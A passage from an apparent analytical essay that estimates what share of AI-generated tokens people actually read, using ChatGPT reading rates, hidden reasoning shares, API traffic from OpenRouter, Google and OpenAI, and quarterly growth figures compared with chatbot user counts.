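The reading probabilities must be lower than before, because reading one sentence of an answer no longer counts as reading all of it. Suppose people read 60% of the words in ChatGPT's answers, finishing most short answers and abandoning many long ones. Suppose also that they read 2% of what the APIs generate. This is within the range for the invented bug fix, where people who read at least the whole summary read 0.9% to 2.9% of the output. People would then read about 0.9 trillion of the 4.8 trillion tokens, or 19%.

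Hidden reasoning lowers the share that people read further. If 63% of ChatGPT's output were reasoning, as may be true on OpenRouter, the service would generate 3.9 trillion tokens a day to produce the same answers, and the share read would fall to 13%. Reasoning probably makes up between 0% and 63% of ChatGPT's output, since many simple questions don't need much of it.

The table shows how the result changes with the generated share of API tokens.

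| Generated share of API tokens | API tokens generated a day | Read share, no reasoning in ChatGPT | Read share, 63% reasoning in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 trillion | 41% | 19% |
| 5% | 3.4 trillion | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 6.8 trillion | 12% | 9% |

All three values have some support. In OpenRouter's traffic from February to May 2025, the median model generated 10% of the tokens it handled. The agents that wrote molecular simulations generated 1.7% to 4.9%, and the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* recorded less than 1% in both periods.

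The reading probabilities are also uncertain. If people read 40% of the words in ChatGPT's answers and 0.5% of what the APIs generate, the share read in the middle row falls to 12% without reasoning and 8% with it. The 0.5% would fit if people read only the agent's summary and no one read anything from half of all agent work.

For a high estimate, suppose people read 80% of the words in ChatGPT's answers. Suppose also that a third of the tokens the APIs generate come from chatbots, that users can see 37% of those because the rest are reasoning, and that they read 80% of what they can see. People would then read about 10% of everything the APIs generate. The read share in the middle row would be 31% without reasoning in ChatGPT and 20% with it.

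People could be reading most outputs if API traffic comes mainly from agents that re-send a lot of text. If all API traffic looked like the Claude Opus period in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, people would read the outputs of 87% of calls and, without reasoning in ChatGPT, 57% of generated tokens. The APIs' 68 trillion tokens a day would then be almost entirely repeated input, with few calls and little new text. A total that large therefore doesn't necessarily mean that machines are writing vast amounts of unread text.

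The share that people read looks much smaller when divided by processed tokens. The 0.9 trillion tokens that people read are 1.3% of the 68 trillion tokens processed by the APIs plus the text of ChatGPT's answers. This is closer to the 0.4% in *dark tokens*, and repeated input lowers both figures.

### Token use is growing faster than the number of users

Google's API traffic has grown much faster than the audience for its chatbot. According to Rijo's quarterly figures, API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the Gemini app's monthly users grew about 1.5-fold.

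| Quarter | API tokens a minute | Gemini app monthly users | API tokens a day for each app user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 650 million | 15,500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | over 750 million | 19,200 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 950 million | 33,300 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | over 1 billion | 46,100 |

The last column only compares the two growth rates. It doesn't show how many tokens an app user consumes, because the API's customers are other companies and developers.

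The gap widened in the last three months of the year, when API traffic grew 40% or more while the app's user count grew about 5%. OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. Its API rate grew two and a half times between October 2025 and March 2026, while ChatGPT went from over 800 million weekly users to more than 900 million.

If people's habits and the length of API calls stayed the same, growth like this would have lowered the read share from 56% in October 2025 to 38% now. The October figure is based on 10,000 tokens per API call and the same reading probabilities as before. The two APIs handled 13 billion tokens a minute that month, or about 19 trillion a day, and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have sent about 2.9 billion messages a day at the mid-2025 rate. The actual fall could be larger, since the 38% figure uses OpenAI's API rate from March.

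But longer API calls could cancel out that whole fall. If the average call grew from 10,000 tokens to about 24,000 over the year, API calls would have increased only as fast as ChatGPT messages, and the read share would still be 56%. That much growth is plausible, because the average request on OpenRouter became nearly four times as long between early 2024 and late 2025, more than doubling each year.

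User counts also miss increases in how much each person uses a chatbot. Pichai (2025) said that queries in the Gemini app had tripled in one quarter. Some of the increase may have been requests for images, which people don't read, because Google's image generator, Nano Banana, went viral at about that time. But the app's daily requests also kept up with Google's total token count over the year to May 2026.

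Growth in API requests can even add human readers. When a bank puts a Gemini-based assistant in its own app, Google's API total rises and the number of Gemini app users stays the same, although the bank's customers may read every answer.

Data on Codex also give reason not to assume that each user is leaving more work unread. In March 2026, OpenAI said that Codex had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months before, and that usage was growing more than 70% a month. A fivefold increase over three months is about 71% a month, so almost all of the growth in usage could have come from new users. But OpenAI didn't define "usage", and its own researchers' spending on agents has since grown far faster than the number of researchers could have.

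Growth in API tokens is good evidence that software is handling more text relative to the number of chatbot users. It is weaker evidence that people read a smaller share of the outputs, because longer calls, heavier use by each person and new chatbots built on the API could all produce the same figures.
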